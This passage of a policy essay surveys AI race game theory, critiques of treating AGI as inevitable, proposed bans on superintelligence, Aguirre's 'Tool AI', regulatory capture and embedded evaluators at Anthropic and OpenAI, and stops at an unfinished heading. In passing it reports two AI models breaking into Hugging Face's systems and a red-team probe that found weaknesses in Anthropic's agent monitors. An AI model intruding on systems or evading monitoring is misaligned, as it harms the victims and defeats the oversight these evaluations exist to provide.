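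They lower the payoff when both sides race from 2 to 1, because haste makes it more likely that people lose control of AI, misuse it or start a war to stop a rival from getting it. They also argue that a race leaves less time for safety research. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next one replaces it.

They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner might not dominate anyone. A small lead might not be enough, and rivals could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre where it runs. They also raise the payoff when both countries hold back from 3 to 5, because cooperation could reduce the danger from AI and perhaps the risk of war. These changes make the game a stag hunt, in which a country does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is more than 33 percent likely to do the same.

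Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers, but the order of the payoffs matters, and it depends heavily on the last change. Someone who rejected their argument about theft and sabotage and restored the 4 would still have a stag hunt, since 5 is more than 4, but someone who doubted that cooperation was worth 5 would not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that rivals cooperated during the Cold War, but they don't estimate how likely an agreement on AI is, and they leave open what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

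*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, gives a rule for telling which game the countries are in. If nobody builds superintelligence, everyone gets 0. A country that builds it alone either wins or causes doom. If winning is worth 1 and doom is worth −9, building alone at a 10 percent chance of doom is worth (0.9 × 1) − (0.1 × 9), which is 0. Above 10 percent, a country would prefer that nobody build it, and the game is a stag hunt. The threshold is 1 percent if doom is worth −99, and 50 percent if it is worth −1.

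According to the post, Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 percent or more. At those odds, an agreement not to build superintelligence could be stable if they consider doom at least nine times as bad as winning is good. Some people might value winning more than that. A commenter noted that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing could see it as the difference between dying and living almost forever.

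The worse it would be to lose the race, the surer the countries need to be of each other, though the game they are playing stays the same. In the stag hunt between the two companies, pacing alone gave 0. If it gave −2, a company would have to be more than 75 percent sure that its rival would also pace before pacing was the better choice. The post's author accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part.

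### Whether the players can choose a different prize

Most of these models fix the prize in advance. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team is building the AI. Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one country will develop AGI, so even a country on the normal programme is working towards it. They say later work could relax this assumption to allow for AGI never emerging.

Askell and colleagues leave companies a little more room to opt out. They count a willingness to abandon unsafe projects as part of responsible development. They also point out that AI companies may be in a perpetual race to stay ahead of one another. If so, AGI is less a final prize than one more product that a company could decide not to make.

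Only two models, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's and the forum post's, explicitly let the rivals agree not to build AGI or superintelligence. Neither includes anything else for them to compete for. The post gives not building a value of 0, as if companies that gave up superintelligence would have nothing else to sell.

Changing that one number makes restraint worthwhile at a much lower risk of doom. Suppose that, as long as nobody builds superintelligence, each side can sell controllable tools like those Aguirre wants and earn half of what the winner would have gained. Holding back is now worth 0.5 instead of 0. If doom is still nine times as bad as winning is good, building alone at a 5 percent chance of doom is worth (0.95 × 1) − (0.05 × 9), which is also 0.5. The chance of doom above which holding back is better than building alone has therefore fallen from 10 percent to 5.

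The models answer the critics better on market structure than on the goal of building AGI. The papers vary the number of rivals, the hostility between them and the division of the prize, and they recommend policies to change all three. The players in each calculation take the payoffs as given, but this lets the modeller work out what happens when someone changes them. Most of the models assume that the players want AGI.

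### Talk of a race may help to start one

In a stag hunt, talk alone could cause a race. Suppose each company thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to pace, so both pace. Then politicians and journalists say every day that the rival is racing, and each company's estimate drops to 40 percent. Each now expects to do better by racing, so both race and the claim becomes true, even though the technology and the payoffs haven't changed. In a prisoner's dilemma, such talk would do no extra harm, because both companies would be racing anyway.

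One of the critics' main complaints, that people talk a race into existence, has also come from within the AI safety field. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, raised it early in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), which shared the best-paper award at a conference on AI and ethics. They separated the risks of a race from the risks of describing AI development as one. They warned that companies might cut corners on safety and that conflict could become more likely, and they looked for descriptions of AI that would encourage cooperation. Ó hÉigeartaigh knew the formal models well, since Armstrong and colleagues had thanked him for discussing theirs.

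*Killer Apps* (2019), a report from the Washington national security think tank CNAS, also argued that the story of an "AI arms race" rested on a mistaken view of the risks and created new ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that by starting to race, a country can convince its rival that racing is necessary and mutual restraint is hopeless.

Part of the evidence is a gap between American claims about China and what China seems to be doing. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI. In a 2025 paper that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh found that neither China's public statements nor the available evidence on its investment supported the view that it was racing to AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote with Matthew Rendall, still held in October 2026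 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

If that is right, many Americans have feared a race that China had not joined. But this doesn't show that their fear will make China join. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and it could speed up for its own reasons. Secret programmes would also leave little public evidence. If years of American race talk have not yet made China race to superintelligence, that talk may have less effect than the argument suggests.

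There is better evidence that race talk weakens restraint at home. OpenAI has argued that certain rules, including some on copyrighted material, would harm America's chances against China. The US government's 2025 AI plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. When Amodei proposed pacing in September 2026, President Trump rejected it as a gift to China and said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Trump might have opposed the proposal anyway, but citing the race let him reject it without disputing the danger.

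## Whether the proposals assume that AGI will be built

Critics say that the field's policy proposals, like most of the formal models, assume that somebody will build AGI. In their view, anyone who proposes to license, pace or share the development of AGI has already accepted that it will be built.

### The critics' case

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, wrote in 2025 that AGI had become "the argument to end all other arguments". It argued that the idea is so vague and grand that it takes priority over every other aim. It gave the example of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the climate costs of AI by saying that people aren't set up to coordinate on climate change. On this reasoning, the world should build more data centres and let AGI solve the problem.

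AI Now also thinks that talk of AGI gives the industry's path a "veneer of inevitability". If people assume that some company will build AGI whatever the others do, governments have an excuse to do nothing about the AI already in use. AI Now partly blames people who warn of extinction. It thinks they make AI look all-powerful, which helps the industry and feeds the idea of an arms race with China, and that they narrow the policy debate to a choice between speeding up and slowing down.

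O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, writes in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that once people accept AGI as inevitable, "we stop asking whether it should be built". In O'Sullivan's view, anyone who calls "alignment" (making AI systems do what people want) the central problem already assumes that superhuman AI will exist and that the difficulty is technical rather than political. O'Sullivan also thinks the prediction of AGI can fulfil itself, because investors fund AGI when it seems near, researchers follow the money, and other kinds of AI are left with too few resources.

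AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates how automated systems affect people, made a similar case in a 2025 position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. In it, Müller and Spielkamp argue that AGI starts as speculation and then becomes "the given assumption" that limits every other policy choice. They would rather treat AGI as one possible outcome, which governments can promote or avoid.

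Sixteen researchers, some of them at Google and the AI company Hugging Face, brought the argument to their own profession in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. One is that people who use the word think they share a goal when they don't. For example, OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by what it can do, but the company reportedly agreed with Microsoft that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Another, the "goal lottery", is that a field can adopt a goal because of luck or incentives, without good scientific or social reasons.

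Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers set more specific goals, pursue many of them at once and let more people help choose them. They admit that they can't rule out keeping AGI as the goal if it were better defined. But people usually want AGI as a goal because it offers the whole field a single vision, which is hard to combine with pursuing many goals. This case against AGI as a goal doesn't depend on AGI being impossible.

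### Two chief executives on the future

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) looks for the language of inevitability in two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (about 1,000 words) and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (about 10,000 words). Altman and Amodei run rival companies and differ in their attitudes to risk, so a pattern in both essays is harder to attribute to one man's style.

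Barkett finds four such patterns. Amodei and Altman both distance themselves from hype and then make enormous predictions. Amodei complains of AI leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", then forecasts a doubling of the human lifespan. Both also present AGI as the next stage of history. Altman moves from the Stone Age through farming and industry to the "Intelligence Age", and sums up decades of disputed research and costly bets as "deep learning worked".

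The other two patterns concern what the essays play down. Both essays admit risks but quickly return to optimism. Altman, for example, mentions "extremely high-stakes challenges" and adds in the next sentence that "the upside is so tremendous". Both essays also make their writers' companies seem indispensable without discussing competitors, revenue or investors. Barkett concludes that the companies' position pushes their leaders to write this way, whatever their personal preferences. Futures in which AGI development goes more slowly, or other institutions lead it, "simply do not appear".

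The evidence that Altman treats AGI as inevitable is stronger than the evidence that Amodei does. In the passage that Barkett relies on most, Amodei says that humanity was already heading towards democracy and the rule of law, and that AI "offers an opportunity to get us there more quickly". This is a prediction about politics rather than about whether AGI will be built, and people can turn down an opportunity. Even Altman suggests that the Intelligence Age depends partly on what people choose, since he describes the path to it as "paved with compute, energy, and human will".

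Barkett acknowledges that a close reading can't show whether the essays persuaded anybody. The essays are also visions of the future, not plans for governing AI, so they are weak evidence of what the safety field's proposals assume. Amodei has since written such a plan, and in his essays on pacing he treats the speed of AI as something people can choose. But he still calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable". A critic could fairly read "infeasible" as implying that AGI is inevitable, though "undesirable" is a judgement that Amodei has to defend.

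### Four attitudes in the proposals

The proposals' wording shows four attitudes to AGI. Some writers think it will come and people must manage it. Others think it will come unless somebody stops it. Some want it to wait until certain conditions hold, and some say nobody should build it. These attitudes can overlap, because a person who expects AGI to come unless somebody stops it may want either a delay or a permanent ban.

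The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse mostly write about how to manage the arrival of superintelligence. In a passage that Müller and Spielkamp quote, they warn that "some challenges will arise before superintelligence can help", which leaves uncertain only what will happen first. Amodei's pacing plan, OpenAI's promise to assist a rival that is close to AGI, and the 2023 plan for a multinational consortium that would have built AGI itself also assume that AGI will be built. Anthropic's framework for testing and auditing doesn't address whether anyone should build AGI, and a company that passed every check could go ahead. The critics' objection is strong against all of these.

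The objection has supporters inside the field too. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty to stop the race, consider licensing and a joint project inadequate. They argue that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, "including regulators or an international standards body". A licence offers little protection if the official granting it can't tell whether the system is safe.

The forecast that AGI will come unless somebody stops it doesn't imply that AGI is inevitable, though it is often mistaken for that belief. In a footnote, Müller and Spielkamp say that technological determinism often takes a pessimistic tone, and give as an example Yudkowsky's 2023 essay calling on the world to shut AI development down. But Yudkowsky was asking governments to prevent the outcome he predicted. Miotti does the same in urging them to prohibit superintelligence "while we still can".

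*How to not build AGI* (Aguirre, 2025) begins with the words "AGI is not inevitable". Aguirre points out that the only known way to make powerful general AI is through computations so difficult and expensive that, in a sense, "*not* doing them is easy". Rivalry makes stopping hard, because nobody wants to stop alone.

Scher and colleagues would halt progress "until AI development can proceed without these risks". The Future of Life Institute's statement calls for a prohibition that is "not lifted before" there is both scientific consensus and public support.

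Fewer proposals reject development outright. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, want to "permanently ban" superintelligence, according to a release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a bill in the United Kingdom also seeks a ban. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reproduces a draft treaty whose opening article says that each country "shall not develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" superintelligence and names no condition that would end the ban.

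Sanders and Casar are politicians, but some people at AI companies support their bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes endorsements from an OpenAI safety researcher and from Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz said that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which is closer to supporting a delay than a permanent ban.

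### Aguirre's controllable tools

In *Engineering the future*, a later chapter of the same work, Aguirre argues that AGI is not the only kind of AI worth having, and that people could refuse it without giving up most of what they hope to gain from the technology. He describes what the industry could build instead, which he calls "Tool AI".

Aguirre defines AGI as the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. A tool lacks at least one of these. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. A small language model is general but weak. DeepMind's AlphaGo plays the board game Go brilliantly but does nothing else. Systems with two of the properties, such as an "oracle" that answers hard questions on any subject but takes no action, are more useful and more dangerous than systems with one. Aguirre compares tools to a chainsaw, which is dangerous in a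 different way from a pet tiger.

Developers could also combine several limited AI systems with ordinary software. The combined system might be very general and very capable, but people could understand how its parts worked together, and no single opaque part would come close to AGI.

Aguirre's standard for control requires people to be closely involved in what a system does and to make the key decisions themselves. Where a system acts on its own, its developer must guarantee limits on what it can do. This guarantee consists of a number for the probability of failure and a reason to believe the number, as engineers provide in other industries where failures kill people. The best reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the program down. When Aguirre wrote, in early 2025, programmers could prove only simple properties of quite short programs. He hoped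 that AI would help them prove much more, and called this plan very ambitious.

He thinks "we may lose surprisingly little" by stopping short of AGI. Medicine already has biologists and chemists, who could work much faster with better tools. He accepts that some cures would come later and calls this "a real cost". But if AGI offers some enormous benefit that tools can't provide, people can still build it once they know how to do so safely, and almost everyone will share in the benefit. The argument is stronger for a short delay than for one of several decades, because people who fall ill in the meantime would miss out.

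Aguirre, one of the field's best-known campaigners, also suggests an "Apollo project" for trustworthy AI as an alternative to the Manhattan Project for AGI that some Americans want. The government would pay for secure chips, ways of proving that AI systems have features such as an off switch, verifiably secure software, and scientific research that uses AI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who are among the strongest critics of AGI, want something similar. They suggest spreading computing power more evenly among different goals instead of putting most of it into AGI.

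Tools would bring problems of their own. Aguirre expects that even without AGI, AI would displace many workers over a period of years, and that scammers and advertisers would use it to manipulate people. He also wants strong restrictions on which models developers may release for anyone to modify, since users can strip out the safeguards. Asked whether society can manage all this, he gives "a clear...maybe", and only for systems about as powerful as the best ones of early 2025. Today's frontier models are far more capable, so his answer may not cover them. It would also be hard to keep tools from becoming more autonomous, since a company could let an oracle act on its own answers, and customers might pay more for that.

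Tool AI is still the clearest sign that someone in the field has considered a future without AGI and found it attractive. But Aguirre doesn't rule out AGI permanently. He would keep it out "at least for a while!", and his licensing scheme has a procedure for approving it.

### Bans that last "until" AI is safe

It is hard to say whether a conditional ban assumes that AGI will be built. The condition "not until it is safe" prohibits a company from building AGI now, but to a critic it can sound like a promise to build it later.

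Suppose that in 2045 researchers prove that they can control a superintelligence, but most people still don't want one. Scher and colleagues want to prevent its "premature" creation, so their agreement would have achieved its main purpose. Governments could keep the halt in place, but only for another reason, such as mass unemployment. Under the Future of Life Institute's statement, the ban would remain for as long as the public objected, because the statement also requires "strong public buy-in". The ban is "not lifted before" both conditions are met, which leaves open whether it would end even then.

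The statement therefore leaves open whether anyone should ever build superintelligence, while the draft agreement comes closer to treating the question as one of when to build it. Sympathetic readers have tended to read the statement, too, as calling for a temporary halt. The Center for AI Safety called it a "moratorium", and Mowshowitz titled a post about it *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

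How long the wait could last also matters. The pause on other advanced AI in Sanders and Casar's bill could end within a few years, once a new federal agency had written its rules, even if no one had solved the problem of control. Scher and colleagues' condition might never be met, which would make their halt permanent in practice.

The critics can't easily reject conditional bans, because some of them ask for something similar. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) objects that alignment research "presupposes an affirmative answer" to the question of whether to build AGI. It would shift the burden of proof to the people who want AGI, who would have to show that the risks are manageable, but it says this does not entail a prohibition. O'Sullivan's democratic options include requiring developers to show that a system is safe before they deploy it and setting international limits on the most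 dangerous research. The licences and treaties that the safety field proposes would do much the same.

### Refusing only superintelligence

ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, on the campaign's website, says that "we can prevent this risk by prohibiting the development of superintelligent AI". A reader could take this to permit anything less powerful, including AGI. Whether that reading is fair depends on which systems a law would prohibit.

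Scher and colleagues also want to prevent superintelligence, but they would stop progress well short of it, before anyone creates an AGI that could automate AI research and so lead quickly to superintelligence. Their plan therefore rules out the kind of AGI that frontier developers most want, even though the paper's title doesn't mention AGI.

The Future of Life Institute's statement sets a much higher threshold. Its preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A company could build a system that did every office job as well as a typical employee and still comply. Yet the preamble lists "human economic obsolescence" as a concern, and such a system could make many people obsolete. When the institute announced the statement, it praised the potential benefits of AI tools and condemned the pursuit of superintelligence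 without public consent, but it took no clear position on AGI, which lies between the two. The critics have a point here, because the statement rejects superintelligence but leaves companies free to build AGI.

Whether the Sanders bill assumes that AGI will be built may depend on the verb "match". Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. This definition covers AGI. If Brockman is right about GPT-6 Astra, the summary's wording would have outlawed a product that had just gone on sale and required the new agency to supervise its destruction.

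But the press release from Sanders's office that day described systems that "surpass human intelligence", and Cappelletti's report on the bill, unveiled on September 23, also describes a system that "exceeds" human ability. Under that wording, a system that only matched people would escape the permanent ban unless it could disempower humanity. It would still face the temporary pause and then need federal approval before deployment. The difference may be loose drafting rather than a change of mind. The bill has little chance in a Republican Congress, but if it passed, the difference would matter to courts and to companies deciding what they could lawfully build.

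### Whether AGI is possible and whether to build it

Critics who call building AGI a political choice often also doubt that anyone can build it soon. Their doubts looked stronger in 2025 than they do now. AI Now cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. It also pointed to the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, which failed by its own standards after the US government spent a billion dollars on it, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate AI. O'Sullivan adds that since the middle of the last century, researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades.

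AI Now also dismissed "grandiosely named tests" such as Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many disciplines. When the exam came out in early 2025, the best model scored 8 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent when allowed to use tools. AI Now was right that closed-ended questions are a poor substitute for a task like curing cancer, and an exam can't settle whether a system is general. But anyone who expected current methods to stall soon after 2025 was wrong. People still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, in large part because they have no agreed definition of it, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would have predicted.

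The political case for democratic control doesn't depend on whether AGI arrives, as O'Sullivan says explicitly. If anything, democratic control matters more if AGI is possible. Governments have to decide whether to allow the editing of human embryos, for example, because scientists can do it.

Doubting that AGI is possible can even make it harder to oppose. Someone who regards superintelligence as a myth has little reason to support a law against it, and may see a campaign for such a law as more free advertising for the industry. Many of the people who have pressed hardest for governments to refuse or postpone AGI, including Aguirre and Yudkowsky, think companies could build it. O'Sullivan says people stop asking whether anyone should, but these campaigners have asked, and have answered "no" or "not yet".

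Müller and Spielkamp could reply that a campaign against AGI still keeps attention on AGI, when governments have yet to deal properly with the systems that already manage workers and screen citizens. A ban on superintelligence would not answer that complaint. But it concerns priorities, and someone can have the wrong priorities without believing that AGI is inevitable.

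## Who would hold power under the proposals

A ban on superintelligence would need people to decide which systems count as superintelligent and to inspect data centres. Licences, caps and joint projects would need people in similar roles. Critics object that such plans would move power from the market to a few officials, experts and leading companies. The result, they argue, would be technocratic control, with little say for the public.

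The fair comparison for these proposals is with the present, when a few chief executives and their investors, all unelected, decide how fast to build AI and what to release. Even a technocratic licensing agency could give the public more influence than it has now.

### Rules that suit the companies that propose them

Regulatory capture happens when rules meant to restrain an industry end up protecting its established companies. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* gives the example of drug companies designing an approval process so costly that no cheap generic can get through, and accuses Amodei of trying something similar with AI safety. The left-leaning New Republic was also suspicious, and mocked Amodei's June 2026 framework as a way to stop "the products that are making him rich" from killing everybody.

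The AI Now Institute complained in 2025 that most safety efforts had been voluntary and led by industry. It pointed out that the British and American AI safety institutes had worked on testing standards with companies such as Anthropic. It also objected to SB 813, a California bill that, in its account, would have let companies certify their own models as safe and then use the certificate as a defense in lawsuits over harm.

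Yet AI Now also describes how hard much of the industry fought SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill covered only the largest companies and their most advanced models. Anthropic first opposed it, then gave it hedged support. If safety rules reliably protected the leading companies, those companies should have welcomed this one. More likely, they favour rules they expect to be cheap to follow and resist the rest. If so, the risk of capture depends on what each rule requires.

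Amodei made a similar point in an August 2026 reply on X to the investor Gavin Baker. He thinks people in Silicon Valley are too quick to equate regulation with capture, and wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. California's SB 53, for example, exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its heavier duties. Anthropic's preferred version of pacing would apply only to the very best models, so it "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs and helps challengers".

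The arithmetic of waiting periods supports him as long as the wait applies only to the leading company. But in the same post he also supports government testing of open-weight models as they get closer to the frontier. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make up the trained system, so anyone can run or modify it, and the developer can't recall the copies. A regulator could withdraw a dangerous closed model after release but would have to stop an open one beforehand. Stopping a release is a sensible precaution if the model is dangerous, but it would fall hardest on companies that give away the kind of product Anthropic sells. Challengers could therefore gain from pacing and then face stricter treatment just as they caught up.

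### Whether AI concentrates power by its nature

Amodei's post also argues that AI "*structurally*" tends to concentrate power, and that regulation isn't the cause. He attributes this mainly to scaling laws, the regular way in which models improve as developers use more computing power, so whoever has the most chips can build the best model. He argues that publishing a model's weights helps only a little, because people still need chips to run it.

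The claim that the technology gives a few companies their power treats that power as natural rather than as the result of people's decisions. The claim is partly right, because training a frontier model costs so much that few organisations can afford it, whatever the law. But the cost doesn't determine who those organisations are, who owns them or what they may do with the models.

Water companies have the same problem. A second company would have to lay its own pipes under the same streets, so one company can supply a town more cheaply than two. Economists call this a "natural monopoly". Towns have responded by owning the waterworks, or by letting a private company run them and limiting its prices. Similarly, a government could own a large share of the chips, require companies to rent them to others on equal terms, or block mergers between chip owners and AI developers.

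Amodei partly shares this view. He thinks the right rules could "institutionally constrain the power of the frontier AI companies". He therefore treats the small number of leading companies as a product of the technology, but their power over everyone else as something institutions can limit.

### Evaluators who work inside the companies

Amodei's plan for pacing the frontier begins with outside evaluators who work inside each company. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them, and that this kind of monitoring fails without the threat of heavy fines.

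Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earned that much, the money would come from people who had invested heavily in Anthropic. If they earned $80,000, they would eventually apply for jobs at the company they were judging. He compares the plan to Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved the energy company's misleading accounts before it collapsed in 2001.

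Amodei had suggested METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR had about 35 employees, while Anthropic had thousands. METR disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It refuses cash from those companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a great deal of money. Gyges also traces part of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. The link is a $10 million grant from a programme at RAND, and Gyges admits to having no proof that Coefficient Giving meant the money for METR.

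A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out the terms. METR would publish the results of its risk assessments, and Anthropic accepted that evaluators should own no shares in a company they assess. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received desks, equipment and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove information in categories fixed in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

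This last power mattered in November, when METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the removals, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster, so competition limited what the public could learn about the pace of AI research.

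The assessment still worried people in the field, some of whom called for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In an earlier exercise, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Evaluators can therefore find real problems and influence public debate without legal authority over companies.

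### OpenAI's narrower terms

Altman had promised in September that evaluators at OpenAI would also get employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is much narrower than an employee's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described the nonprofit's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff would spend six weeks reviewing selected tests of OpenAI's models. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on any request for more access, and can ask Transluce to remove non-public information from its report.

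Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap because one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued in September that testing finished models could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Under Transluce's agreement, evaluators might spot such a problem in an internal model, but they could report it only to OpenAI and the safety committee of its foundation's board.

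Apollo got a longer stay, with six people at OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). But if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a condition quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). An employee who wanted to report a problem quietly would have little reason to go to Apollo.

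Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages, and that interviews with employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily let in good evaluators, but concludes that the company has not kept Altman's promise.

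These agreements address Karpf's worry about pay better than his worry about authority. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, which gave it a strong reason not to upset its client. METR takes no cash from AI companies, and Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot beyond computing costs and office facilities. OpenAI's rules also provide for "cool off periods", a common remedy when people move between an industry and its overseers. But an unpaid evaluator still needs the company's goodwill to get access, and no law requires either company to grant that access.

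Karpf's comparison with banks supports making evaluators compulsory rather than giving up on them. The American agency that supervises national banks gets most of its funding from fees those banks must pay, so an industry can fund its overseers without choosing them. Amodei's November outline for a law included embedded evaluators. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic also planned to propose by December 15 how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence. A good law of this kind would meet much of Karpf's objection, though he would have reason to distrust one that Anthropic drafted.

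### How closely governments would have to watch

A legal limit on training works only if governments know who has large numbers of chips, where the chips are and roughly what they are computing. Officials can learn this from sales records, power use, inspections or devices built into the chips. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier AI. If the limit also covers research, governments have to watch what scientists study and publish, which is much harder without intruding on ordinary intellectual life.

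Few people would notice the chip monitoring at first, because the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires registration only for groups of more than 16 advanced chips. But suppose better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, the low end of the estimates Barnett cites. The threshold would then have to fall to about five chips after one year and fewer than two after two years to keep unregistered groups of chips from reaching the same abilities. By the third year, officials would be tracking single chips. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research to prevent this, so their plan would increase surveillance of scientists to limit surveillance of computers.

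Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader case against such restrictions in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations are slow to change how they work. They call policies that limit who can have powerful AI "nonproliferation", and argue that governments would need increasingly harsh measures to enforce them as training became cheaper.

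They also think nonproliferation would create new dangers. If only a few companies may build powerful models, thousands of products will depend on the same ones, and a flaw in one model will expose every product built on it. The strategy can also fail as soon as somebody leaks a restricted model.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience instead, which means making society better at withstanding and recovering from harm, whoever causes it. When someone asks a model to write a persuasive email, the request doesn't reveal whether a marketer or a fraudster will send it, so email filters and browsers are better places to stop the fraud. Resilience also spreads responsibility among many institutions, such as banks, hospitals and software companies, so that no single authority has to get everything right.

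The Hugging Face attack gives this argument some support, because the victim's defences worked faster than the developer's oversight. According to Nolan, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

But resilience works only if society survives the initial damage. It suits fraud and most hacking, where people can repair the harm and learn from it, much better than an engineered pandemic or an AI that nobody can switch off. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will escape control in this way. That doubt is a good reason to prefer resilience, but anyone who thinks such a disaster fairly likely has good reason to want limits as well.

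Resilience also would not limit competition among AI companies, which could go on building the same systems at the same speed while everyone else paid to prepare for the results. That may not satisfy critics whose main complaint is that the AI safety field accepts competition as given. Resilience avoids giving officials new power over AI companies, but the companies would keep most of the power they have now.

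### One project without a rival

A single project to build AGI would be the most concentrated arrangement. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson study the effects of advanced AI at the research organisation Forethought. Their paper *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single Western project, perhaps modelled on the Manhattan Project, with several competing ones.

They found it unclear how a merger would affect racing or security. It would end the race among Western companies, but China might feel more threatened by one large government-backed programme and speed up its own. A single project would give spies fewer places to break into, but it would also be a more valuable target.

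Hadshar and Davidson were more confident that a single project would concentrate power. Several developers can expose each other's abuses and offer customers an alternative. If they merged, whoever ran the combined project would have no domestic rival with comparable technology. For this reason, they tentatively guessed that a single project would be a bad idea, and they called for more research.

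At least some people in AI safety share the critics' fear of concentrated power, and have used it to argue against one of the field's best-known structural ideas. Their analysis also points to a danger in ending competition, which is what the winner might do to everyone else afterwards, even if the AI works as its owners intend. The formal models, in which fewer rivals usually make a race safer, mostly leave this out.

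The AI Now Institute argues that promoting national monopolies doesn't necessarily make a country more competitive, and that talk of an arms race makes any restraint on corporate power look unpatriotic. A government that merged its AI companies to win a race against China could create a powerful monopoly without gaining a lead.

This fear applies much less to caps and bans. An inspector who can refuse permission for a training run has power over the company but doesn't get a powerful AI to use. The head of a joint project would have both the authority to stop others and the system that nobody else may build. The consortium that Hausenloy and his colleagues proposed in 2023 would have had both, although several governments would have shared control of it. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, the American and Chinese governments could each refuse permission for training, but neither would gain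 a superintelligence by doing so.

### Restrictions on named models in 2026

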